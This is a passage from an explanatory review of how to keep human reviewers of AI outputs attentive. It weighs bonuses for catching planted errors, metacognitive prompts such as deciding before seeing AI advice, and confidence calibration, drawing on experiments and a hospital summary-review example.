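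*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who gain when a task succeeds and lose when it fails. The benefit of checking is still proportional to the AI's error probability, so a moderate fixed penalty has less and less effect as the AI improves. A small change in ability can make these workers suddenly stop checking, even without any bias or misunderstanding.

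The employer could also pay a bounty for each natural error the reviewer corrects. Neither theorem covers this bounty, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final output was right. At p = 0.01, a bounty of 80 produces an effort of 0.8 at an average cost of 0.64 per item, the same as the bonus for planted errors.

Even some rules based only on accuracy can be cheaper than the second theorem suggests. Its proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every value of p, but an employer who knows p can design a rule for that value. For example, at p = 0.01, a bonus of about 97.5 for a flawless batch of 100 items sustains an effort of 0.8 and costs 0.80 per item on average. But the employer would have to verify the whole batch, and a reviewer who did nothing would still win the bonus for the 37% of batches in which the AI made no errors.

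The table compares the rules for a risk-neutral reviewer, with planted errors in 5% of items where the rule uses them.

| What the employer pays for | Payment at p = 0.01 | Payment at p = 0.001 | Average pay per item | What the employer must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct output | 80 | 800 | About 80, then 800 | Every output |
| Each natural error corrected | 80 | 800 | 0.64 | Every correction |
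| A flawless batch | 97.5 per 100 items | 977 per 1,000 items | 0.80 | Every output |
| Each planted error corrected | 16 | 16 | 0.64 | Planted items, plus a sample of other changes |

For this reviewer, the bonus for planted errors is no cheaper on average than the bounty, but it has practical advantages. The employer doesn't need to know p, already has the right answers, and pays small sums often rather than large sums rarely.

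If reviewers dislike risk, paying smaller bonuses more often costs much less. Suppose a reviewer values a payment at its square root and judges each payment separately. Sustaining an effort of 0.8 then requires a bonus of 256 when 5% of items have planted errors, at an average cost of 10.24 per item. Planting errors in 10% of items cuts the bonus to 64 and the average cost to 5.12. If reviewers were paid only for catching natural errors, and these occurred in 1% of items, the bonus would have to be 6,400, at an average cost of 51.20 per item.

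Paying per catch also makes luck matter less than it does under the airports' retraining rules. A reviewer who has an unlucky week earns fewer small bonuses but doesn't lose their position because of it.

### When reviewers recognize planted errors

The calculation so far assumes that planted errors look like natural ones. If reviewers can partly tell them apart, ρ in the equation for effort on an ordinary item becomes the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the item contains a planted error. Suppose the hospital plants errors in 5% of summaries and pays a bonus of 16, but the reviewer sees only a 1% chance that an ordinary summary contains one. Effort on ordinary summaries falls to 0.01 × 16 = 0.16, and so does the share of natural errors that the reviewer corrects.

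Meanwhile, the hospital's records would look excellent. If the reviewer's estimates are right on average, an estimate of 1% for ordinary summaries implies an average estimate of 81% for those with planted errors. Full effort is worthwhile at anything close to 81%, so the reviewer would catch nearly all the planted errors while missing 84% of the natural ones. The hospital would also pay more in bonuses than if the planted errors had been convincing.

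Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. Employers can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce unnatural errors. They can also reuse errors that the AI made and a person corrected. These look natural, but a very reliable AI produces few of them, and errors from an old model may stand out once a new one replaces it.

They are fairly optimistic that reviewers recognizing planted errors won't be a serious problem, since a reviewer should usually have to check an output to discover that it is wrong. They also argue that it does no harm if a planted error is easier to correct than a natural one, as long as it is equally hard to find. In proofreading, for example, most of the work is in reading closely enough to notice a mistake. The airport evidence gives some reason for caution, because screeners who inspected projected threats found a visible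 fault or an unrealistic scenario in about a third of them.

Yin and colleagues tested only a mild form of partial recognition, in which the perceived chance was 80% of the true one. In the hospital example, that would reduce effort from 0.8 to 0.64. Their scheme still did better than the alternatives, but in this and all their other experiments the reviewers were simulated by software that corrected each AI error with probability q(e). The data were real and came from an opinion survey, a protein study and a census survey. For a given precision in the final estimates, the scheme saved about 80% of the budget with the main survey data and 70% with the protein data. In another test, the simulated reviewers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the scheme again did better than the alternatives. These results show that the scheme works if reviewers respond to the bonus roughly as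 the formula predicts, but the experiments didn't test whether people respond that way.

### Whether people slacken when AI improves

Experiments support the prediction that better AI reduces effort, but the reduction can be much smaller than the model implies. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), online participants judged whether statements were true. They had a link to a web search and, in most conditions, an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The experimenters recorded how long people took, whether they clicked the link and whether they said they had used an outside source. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the quality of the information they gathered themselves.

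The participants also gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to the participants' overconfidence in their own information, rather than to distrust of the AI. A reviewer in Yin's model never makes this mistake, because the reviewer's effort can only improve the output.

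Each person judged 30 or 40 statements and learned the right answer after each one, so sustaining effort was easier than in a long shift of approving AI outputs. The incentive problem may be worse in real work. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Agarwal and colleagues cite it as a case where people reduced their effort so much with a more precise AI that overall accuracy was higher with a less precise one. That result would justify choosing a worse AI to keep people attentive, one of the odder responses to the Wharton paradox.

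For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and giving people the rest. They estimate that upgrading from GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, to GPT-5.6 Sol would make the best combination of people and AI barely more accurate than the AI alone. For the hospital, this would justify dropping the reviewer only if every error did equal harm. A policy that maximizes average accuracy can leave a rare, dangerous dose unchecked because the AI was confident about it.

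### What bonuses change

The most direct test of paying for effort is *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 180 online participants. The researchers start by showing that people can over-rely on AI without judging badly. If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the problem oneself takes effort worth 1p, a rational person will accept the AI's answer even when it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own.

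The participants had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's label and confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen the label themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had chosen the label themselves when the AI was unsure.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
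|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose for themselves but gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of labels that people accepted outright. But many people then gave the AI's label anyway, and some said they did this to collect the bonus. People with a bonus on every photograph completed more photographs than anyone else, which does not suggest more careful work. The targeted bonus increased mental workload and reduced the number of photographs people completed.

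Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one reduced it, both with very small p-values. But the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test would give a test statistic of about 0.5, far from statistical significance, whereas their weighted tests gave 5 and 6. The accuracy results could therefore easily be due to chance, even the gain from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people tend to outperform the AI. The changes in reliance are much too large to be due to chance.

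A bonus for catching planted errors would be harder to abuse in this way, because copying the AI's answer would never earn it. But people who looked for the easiest way to earn a bonus in a five-minute task would probably also find out whether flagging everything worked. Targeting the bonus by the AI's confidence has another weakness for the hospital, because it gives reviewers no reason to look for the AI's confident errors. The hospital could plant errors among the AI's confident outputs too.

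In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), putting money at stake made people ask for AI advice less often and answer correctly more often, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI available. Incentives evidently change how much people rely on AI, but more effort improves the result only if people can tell which answers are wrong, which depends partly on what they see while checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online participants checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

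### Beliefs and professional pride

Reviewers outside a laboratory may not know p or ρ. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show in a theoretical model that people who overestimate an AI can withdraw so much effort that a more capable AI makes the combined result worse. Pay for accuracy is vulnerable to this. A reviewer who earns 80 per correct output but believes p is 0.001 when it is 0.01 will choose an effort of 0.08 instead of 0.8. A bonus for catching planted errors avoids the problem because it does not depend on p, but reviewers must believe the announced planting rate. Airport screeners in the laboratory adjusted more to the threats they met than to the rate they had been told, so a hospital that announces a planting rate of 5% would need to plant errors at that rate and let reviewers see that it does.

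The model also assumes that reviewers find checking only a burden. According to Knowledge at Wharton, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Whether this is true depends on what reviewers take pride in. If a reviewer values catching a natural error as much as a payment of 16, that pride alone produces an effort of only 0.16 at p = 0.01 in the simple case. The effort falls further as the AI improves, for the same reason it does under pay for accuracy. Pride in doing each check properly does not depend on p. Something like it, or at least a willingness to follow instructions, may explain why engineering students in the Berlin simulator opened 92% of the readings they needed when the aid had not yet failed.

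Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes theoretical work by Susan Athey and co-authors in which having the authority to decide motivates people to pay attention. This effect is sometimes strong enough to justify leaving them in charge even when the AI would decide better. A reviewer who can stop a faulty summary may check more carefully than one who can only flag it for someone else to decide.

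The best evidence on how many people fit the "rational cheater model" comes from a workplace experiment without AI, in which Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of their 2002 paper, a significant fraction of employees behaved as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to changes in monitoring. The difference was related to how employees felt the employer generally treated them. A bonus for catching planted errors might therefore be wasted on some reviewers who would have checked anyway, and could do harm if they took the planting as a sign of distrust.

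## What prompts to explain, reflect or decide first do to error detection

A metacognitive prompt is easier to introduce than a bonus for catching planted errors, because the hospital only has to add a question to the screen where the reviewer approves a summary. The question can only change how the reviewer checks, and each kind of prompt affects a different part of the work.

| What the supervisor has to do | What it should change | How it can fail |
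|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the machine's answer | The supervisor has an independent answer to compare with the machine's | The supervisor guesses, then switches to the machine's answer |
| Explain the decision in words | The supervisor has to compare the output with the evidence | The supervisor writes a stock phrase or paraphrases the machine's reasoning |
| List reasons the machine may be wrong | The supervisor looks for evidence against the output | The supervisor grows suspicious of correct outputs too |
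| Answer periodic questions about the state of the system | The supervisor looks at the instruments even when no alarm has sounded | The supervisor answers from memory, or looks only when a question is due |
| Expect to justify choices to others | The supervisor puts more effort into every step | The supervisor chooses whatever is easiest to defend |

Most of these prompts appear when the machine has produced something to judge, so they mainly target commission errors. Periodic questions, however, could prevent omission errors. For example, a plant operator who must report the nitrogen flow every ten minutes has to read the gauge even when the automation has raised no alarm.

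Deciding before seeing the AI's answer suits small decisions, such as a diagnosis or a yes-or-no judgement. The hospital can't ask its reviewer to write a whole summary first, since that would remove the reason for having the AI. But it could ask the reviewer to note the three most important facts in the record before opening the AI's summary.

The hospital also has to decide when to require an explanation. If reviewers must write one only when they reject a summary, they can save effort by approving it. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when flagging required typing a correction. Requiring an explanation for approvals too would remove that incentive, but it would take far more time.

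To judge a prompt, we need to know how often people accept wrong advice after seeing it and how often they accept right advice. A prompt that only makes people more suspicious lowers both rates. In signal detection terms, it loosens their criterion for calling advice wrong. A prompt that improves checking should reduce acceptance of wrong advice much more than acceptance of right advice.

### Accountability in the cockpit

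In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied whether accountability reduces automation bias. Social psychologists had already found that people who expect to answer for their judgements are less prone to many other biases. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made significantly fewer errors.

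In a 1998 paper on airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance, but that pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. If so, telling a careless pilot to expect questions afterwards would not have the same result.

Holding people accountable seemed to help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. An error could come from following wrong advice or from rejecting right advice, so the total does not show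 which kind accountability affected.

The effect probably also depends on what people think their audience wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort, but anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. A reviewer who reports to a manager worried about the backlog may find it easier to justify approving a summary than delaying it.

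### A reminder to verify

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a direct test of a prompt. In a task resembling the 1993 flight simulation, students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid announced when they had to press a button.

The first experiment tested how the aid affected 80 students' responses to 100 events. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong directive for another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. When the aid was right, they responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for students without it. The aid therefore improved performance overall but led to errors that students would rarely have made without it.

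The second experiment tried to prevent those errors. Its 144 students worked in 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect on either kind of error. With 48 crews on each side of the comparison, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only an effect of about one error in six or larger. Skitka counted omission and commission errors but did not compare how the crews responded to correct directives, so it is unknown whether the prompt led crews to reject more good advice.

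The prompt could hardly have prevented omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive. It might have prevented commission errors, but the same word appeared with both correct and incorrect directives and didn't indicate where to look.

Teaching crews beforehand about omission and commission errors worked somewhat better. These crews followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for crews given ordinary training and 3.31 for crews told they must verify every directive. Skitka reports that the crews taught about errors did significantly better than both other groups. But with 32 crews in each group and standard deviations of about 2, the difference between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be due to chance. The training did not reduce omission errors.

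Skitka also investigated whether people who follow a wrong directive fail to check the gauges or check them and discount what they see. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was. On average, they showed no preference for the computer or the gauges and followed whichever was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not look. But students reading a scenario have no other tasks and cannot overlook a gauge that the text describes. In the Berlin simulator, some people opened the necessary readings but did not take them in, so a prompt that only makes people look would not have helped them.

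### Deciding before seeing the advice

Interest in prompts revived when researchers found that showing people an AI's reasons often failed to stop them following bad advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions as an alternative. The term comes from medicine, where it refers to devices that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait for the suggestion, which gave them time to form their own view. A third showed the suggestion only if they asked for it.

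The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a good replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table compares people who had no AI, people who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation of it without a forcing function, and people who were given one of the forcing functions. The last row is calculated from the others.

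| | No AI | AI without forcing | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter. But on the meals where the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had never had an AI. Forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice, which evidently still influenced many people who had been given a reason to think for themselves.

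People also appear to have accepted right advice less often, by about five percentage points, though this estimate is rough and the true change could be zero. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing that people relied less on correct predictions. Overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing because the gain on wrong advice and the apparent loss on right advice cancelled out.

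Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting. They also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Those participants would probably have treated any prompt as a formality, and a real workplace can't exclude such people from its results.

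People rated the system with forcing as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more mentally demanding. They liked it slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Employers who choose the prompt their staff prefer may therefore choose one that changes little.

The benefit also varied with need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People with high and low need for cognition both got better at spotting the AI's wrong ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, only the high group got significantly better at the full task, choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rose from 3% to 6%. This modest benefit may not carry over to professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026)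 cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

One explanation is that forcing people to think doesn't make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* proposes that people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort. According to *AI Watchdog*, the five studies in that paper, with 731 people, found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when they made verifying the answer easier than solving the problem. The hospital might gain more by linking every sentence of a summary to the relevant line of the record than by asking the reviewer to reflect. Links and prompts would also work well together, since a reviewer who began to doubt a sentence could check it in seconds.

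### When people add the AI's text to their own

Choosing an ingredient is a simple decision, and a person who rejects the AI's choice must pick another. With written text, people can keep both their own answer and the AI's, and many did in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025).

Their 34 participants each completed eight tasks in which they prepared answers to employees' questions about company policy. A language model drafted each answer from a policy document, and some drafts contained hallucinations, which are plausible statements that the document does not support. The researchers tested three forcing functions. In Formulate, people composed their own answer before using the AI's. The other two, Read First and Highlighting, directed attention to the source document.

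The forcing functions improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations. A participant can improve an answer's wording or completeness while leaving a false statement in it, so these results suggest that the prompts helped people write better answers without helping them catch the AI's errors.

Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two contradicted each other. Deciding first had led these people to form an independent judgement, as intended, but they never compared it with the AI's. A hospital that asks its reviewer to note three facts from the record should therefore also ask whether the summary agrees with each one. Otherwise, the reviewer may note a fact correctly and still miss the error in the summary.

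Participants in the Formulate condition also used more of the AI's text on tasks without the prompt. Ashktorab and colleagues think participants were compensating for their earlier effort. If so, prompting a reviewer on every tenth summary could make the other nine checks worse, and an employer that measured only the prompted summaries would not notice.

### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems now often show a supervisor a plan to approve or correct before they carry out a long task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking people questions about such a plan helps them find its faults. Their 214 online participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One plan left out a necessary step, one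 included a wrong step, and one included irrelevant steps.

Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the known errors.

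The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the group that considered what might change accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that was given no question. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound outputs, though none of the differences between groups was significant on this measure. There is therefore no sign that looking for assumptions made people more suspicious of outputs in general.

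Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but the comparisons support only the claim that it worked better than the other question. One plausible reason is that people can check an assumption against the task as given, whereas imagining a change to the plan distracts them from whether the present plan is right.

When the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had significantly lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without a question, the opposite of the raw results. The model also showed higher accuracy on plans that contained errors, although the raw accuracy was lower on those. A likely explanation is that the model's outcome was coded the wrong way round, so that it predicts inaccurate feedback. If so, the adjusted results would favour the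 assumptions question over no question. Until someone checks the data, the trial is weak evidence for either conclusion.

The questions did not significantly increase participants' reported mental workload. Participants' opinions of the prompts again did not match the prompts' effects. They considered the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question, although people who answered the "what if" question accepted more faulty work.

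Two trials from 2025 also suggest that reflection helps only under some conditions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people made decisions with an AI, first without extra support and then with one of several kinds of support. Reflective questions led them to think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence worked better: people agreed with the AI more when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) split a complex decision into steps and showed people the AI's answer at each one. This helped in some cases, such as hard tasks with misleading advice, if people explicitly considered the intermediate steps.

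### Doubt without an independent check

People often say that prompts made them think harder. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 people who had received such prompts while using an AI search tool. Several said the prompts encouraged them to look for more detail, ask follow-up questions and consult the sources. These accounts explain how a prompt might work, but someone can do all of this and still accept a false answer.

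Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, observed this pattern without using prompts. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip with a language model. They had inserted plausible false information into the model's responses. People who let little of it into their final answers tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. Some of those who let in more hesitated and asked the model follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information.

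Doubt helped these people little because they tried to resolve it by consulting the source of the error. A reviewer who is prompted with "Is this dose right?" could do the same by asking the AI to confirm the dose. A useful prompt would require evidence from somewhere else, such as the line of the patient's record that gives the dose. Such a prompt would also be harder to answer with a stock phrase, and the hospital could check some of the answers.

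Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured the other two directly. So when a prompt fails, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the AI, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each failure would call for a different change to the prompt.

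### Pointing to the doubtful passages

A prompt can also tell people where to look. In a field experiment by the consulting company Accenture and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 140 of Accenture's research staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using text from ChatGPT (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). One group saw highlights for correct passages, possible errors and omissions, another saw them only for errors and omissions, and a third saw none.

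Full highlighting improved the detection of errors and omissions but slowed the work. Highlighting only errors and omissions seemed to give the best balance between accuracy and time. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, does not report detection rates, completion times or how often people removed correct material. The article is also a commentary from a company that sponsors Fortune, which published it.

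The highlights came from a hypothetical tool, and a real one would have to find the errors itself. If it missed some, readers could come to treat unmarked text as safe, as with the hospital AI that marks doubtful summaries. Highlighting is therefore a second automated system that people must supervise, and it needs to be tested with some errors left unhighlighted.

Less precise guidance may avoid part of this problem. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. For example, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of when an AI tends to fail were more promising, and in one study they improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. The hospital could tell its reviewer that the AI often confuses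 a drug's old dose with its new one. The reviewer would then know what to check, though this might not help with other errors, just as practice with missed alarms did not help people in Berlin catch a false diagnosis.

### What happens after the thousandth prompt

These trials used short sessions with frequent errors. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and included a wrong suggestion for a quarter of the meals. In the experiment with AI plans, participants reviewed five outputs in about an hour, and three were faulty. None of the trials had people explain their decisions at intervals during a long watch over automation that rarely fails, and none varied prompts and planted errors independently to test whether the two remedies work better together.

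Suspicion looks more useful in a trial with frequent errors than it would be with a reliable AI. In the meal experiment, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If 2% of 1,000 summaries were faulty, reviewers would correct about four more errors and reject 49 more correct summaries. The hospital might accept that if missing an error were at least 13 times as bad as rejecting a correct summary. Reviewers who can consult the record should also reject correct output less often than people who had to judge carbohydrates from a picture. But a trial in which a quarter or more of the advice is wrong cannot show how many more correct summaries reviewers would reject in practice.

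Frequent errors also keep a prompt meaningful. If three outputs in five are faulty, someone who lists reasons the AI may be wrong will soon find a good one. If only 2% are faulty, "I checked it against the record and found no problem" will be an acceptable answer nearly every time, and reviewers can learn to write it before checking anything.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that repeated prompts may wear off in this way, as people learn to respond without engaging with the question. It also raises the opposite worry, that professionals could come to rely on the prompts and lose the habit of questioning their own reasoning. These are arguments rather than findings, but a 15-minute session could not reveal either problem. The closest thing to a repetitive prompt in these trials was the word "Verify" on every directive in Skitka's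 simulation, which had no measurable effect even among students new to the task.

Prompts also take more time per additional error caught as errors become rarer. Suppose that answering a question about each summary takes 20 seconds and raises the reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 60%. For 1,000 summaries with 20 errors, the reviewer would spend more than five and a half hours answering questions and catch two additional errors. The hospital could ask only about summaries that contain a high-risk drug, but it would then need to ensure that the reviewer did not relax on the rest, as Ashktorab's participants seemed to do when the prompt was absent.

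Testing prompts under realistic conditions would require a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 390 errors in each group. If 2% of summaries contain an error, that means about 19,400 summaries per group, and more if reviewers differ widely in skill. Planting a few errors in every group would reduce the number of summaries needed, but errors would have to stay rare enough not to change how people search.

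Such a trial could also combine the remedies. One group of reviewers would answer prompts, another would meet frequent planted errors, a third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. Doing both might work best because planted errors would ensure that "no problem" was sometimes the wrong answer, and feedback would expose reviewers who had written it without looking, while the prompts might lead reviewers to consider kinds of error that nobody had planted. Researchers would have to run the trial for weeks and count both the errors each group caught and the correct summaries it rejected.

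## Whether confidence comes to match accuracy

A prompt or planted error that does not raise the detection rate could still help if it taught reviewers which of their judgements to doubt. The hospital could then have a colleague reread only the summaries the reviewer was least sure about. This works only if reviewers are less sure about the summaries in which they missed errors.

### Three things to be confident about

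After approving a summary, the hospital reviewer may be 99% sure that the approval was right, believe that the AI gets 95% of its summaries right, and expect to catch nine out of ten of its errors. These are separate beliefs, and any of them can be wrong while the others are accurate.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people judging whether AI generated a video. They can overestimate their score, overestimate how well they did compared with others, or be too sure of a single judgement, and these errors need not occur together. A staff survey that asks only "How confident are you in your work with the AI?" would therefore reveal little.

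The beliefs can also influence each other. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. A reviewer might therefore feel sure of an approval mainly because the AI's summary sounded confident.

An AI's confidence can help people if it is low on its wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that people may make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence more clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

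### Calibrated on average but unable to find the mistakes

One measure of confidence calibration is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If a reviewer marks each of ten reviews "90% sure" and gets seven right, the reviewer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

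The table shows three ways of rating the same ten reviews.

| Confidence ratings | Average confidence | Gap from 70% accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| 70% on all ten | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| 95% on the seven right, 85% on the three wrong | 92% | 22 points | 1.0 |

The reviewer who reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings can't show the hospital which three reviews need a second look. The reviewer with the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy is the most useful to the hospital, because that reviewer's three lowest ratings are on the three mistakes.

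Good calibration is especially easy when errors are rare. For example, the reviewer with sensitivity d′ = 2 and criterion c = 1 catches half of the 20 errors in 1,000 summaries and approves about 968 summaries, ten of which contain an error. If this reviewer were 99% sure of every approval, that confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated, even though the reviewer missed half the errors. If the same reviewer expects to catch 90% of errors, that belief is wrong by 40 percentage points, and the confidence ratings on individual summaries would not reveal it.

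According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), metacognitive sensitivity depends heavily on task performance (d′), so a difference between two groups may reflect only a difference in performance. If a hospital's planted errors become easier to spot, its reviewers' confidence may better distinguish their correct judgments from their mistakes without any improvement in their self-knowledge.

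### Confidence before and after an AI's advice

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured participants' confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. Online participants planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip, and rated both kinds of confidence before and after each one. The AI's advice was a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, and the researchers had removed an important step from it.

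In Study 1, 200 people could ask for the advice or decline it, and they asked for it on 81% of events. When they asked, their plans contained 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% when they declined. People with more confidence in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans when they asked for advice. They wrote more complete plans when they declined it, but that relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two relationships was barely significant (p = 0.046).

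Colombatto and colleagues suggest that AI advice disrupts calibration. But people rated their confidence in planning each event before they saw the advice for it, so only advice on earlier events could have distorted the rating. The advice may instead have changed the scores. People with less confidence in themselves copied more of the AI's plan. That plan was more detailed than what most people wrote alone, so copying could have given the least confident people the most complete plans.

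In Study 2, the researchers removed the choice by randomly assigning 300 people to receive either advice on two of the four events or no advice. More confident people now wrote more complete plans, and the advice did not significantly change that relationship (p = 0.154). The advice could still have had a small effect, but the pattern in Study 1 probably had more to do with who asked for advice and how they used it than with simply receiving it.

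The missing steps are closer to the hospital's problem. In Study 2, the researchers removed two further steps from each plan. People who saw the incomplete advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. Yet afterward they were more confident in the AI than people who had not seen its advice. Evidently, omissions that people didn't notice did not reduce their trust, which fits the feedback loop Reichenbach and colleagues proposed for complacency.

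Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves. The evidence for this is weaker, because average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. People who received advice gave ratings that followed their earlier ratings less closely, which shows that their confidence changed more but not that it rose.

In Study 2, people with more confidence in themselves included more of the missing steps, whether or not they had advice. Confidence in the AI did not predict how many they included. Asking reviewers how confident they are in their own ability might therefore be a better way to identify those who miss omissions than asking how much they trust the AI.

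### Less reliance without better self-knowledge

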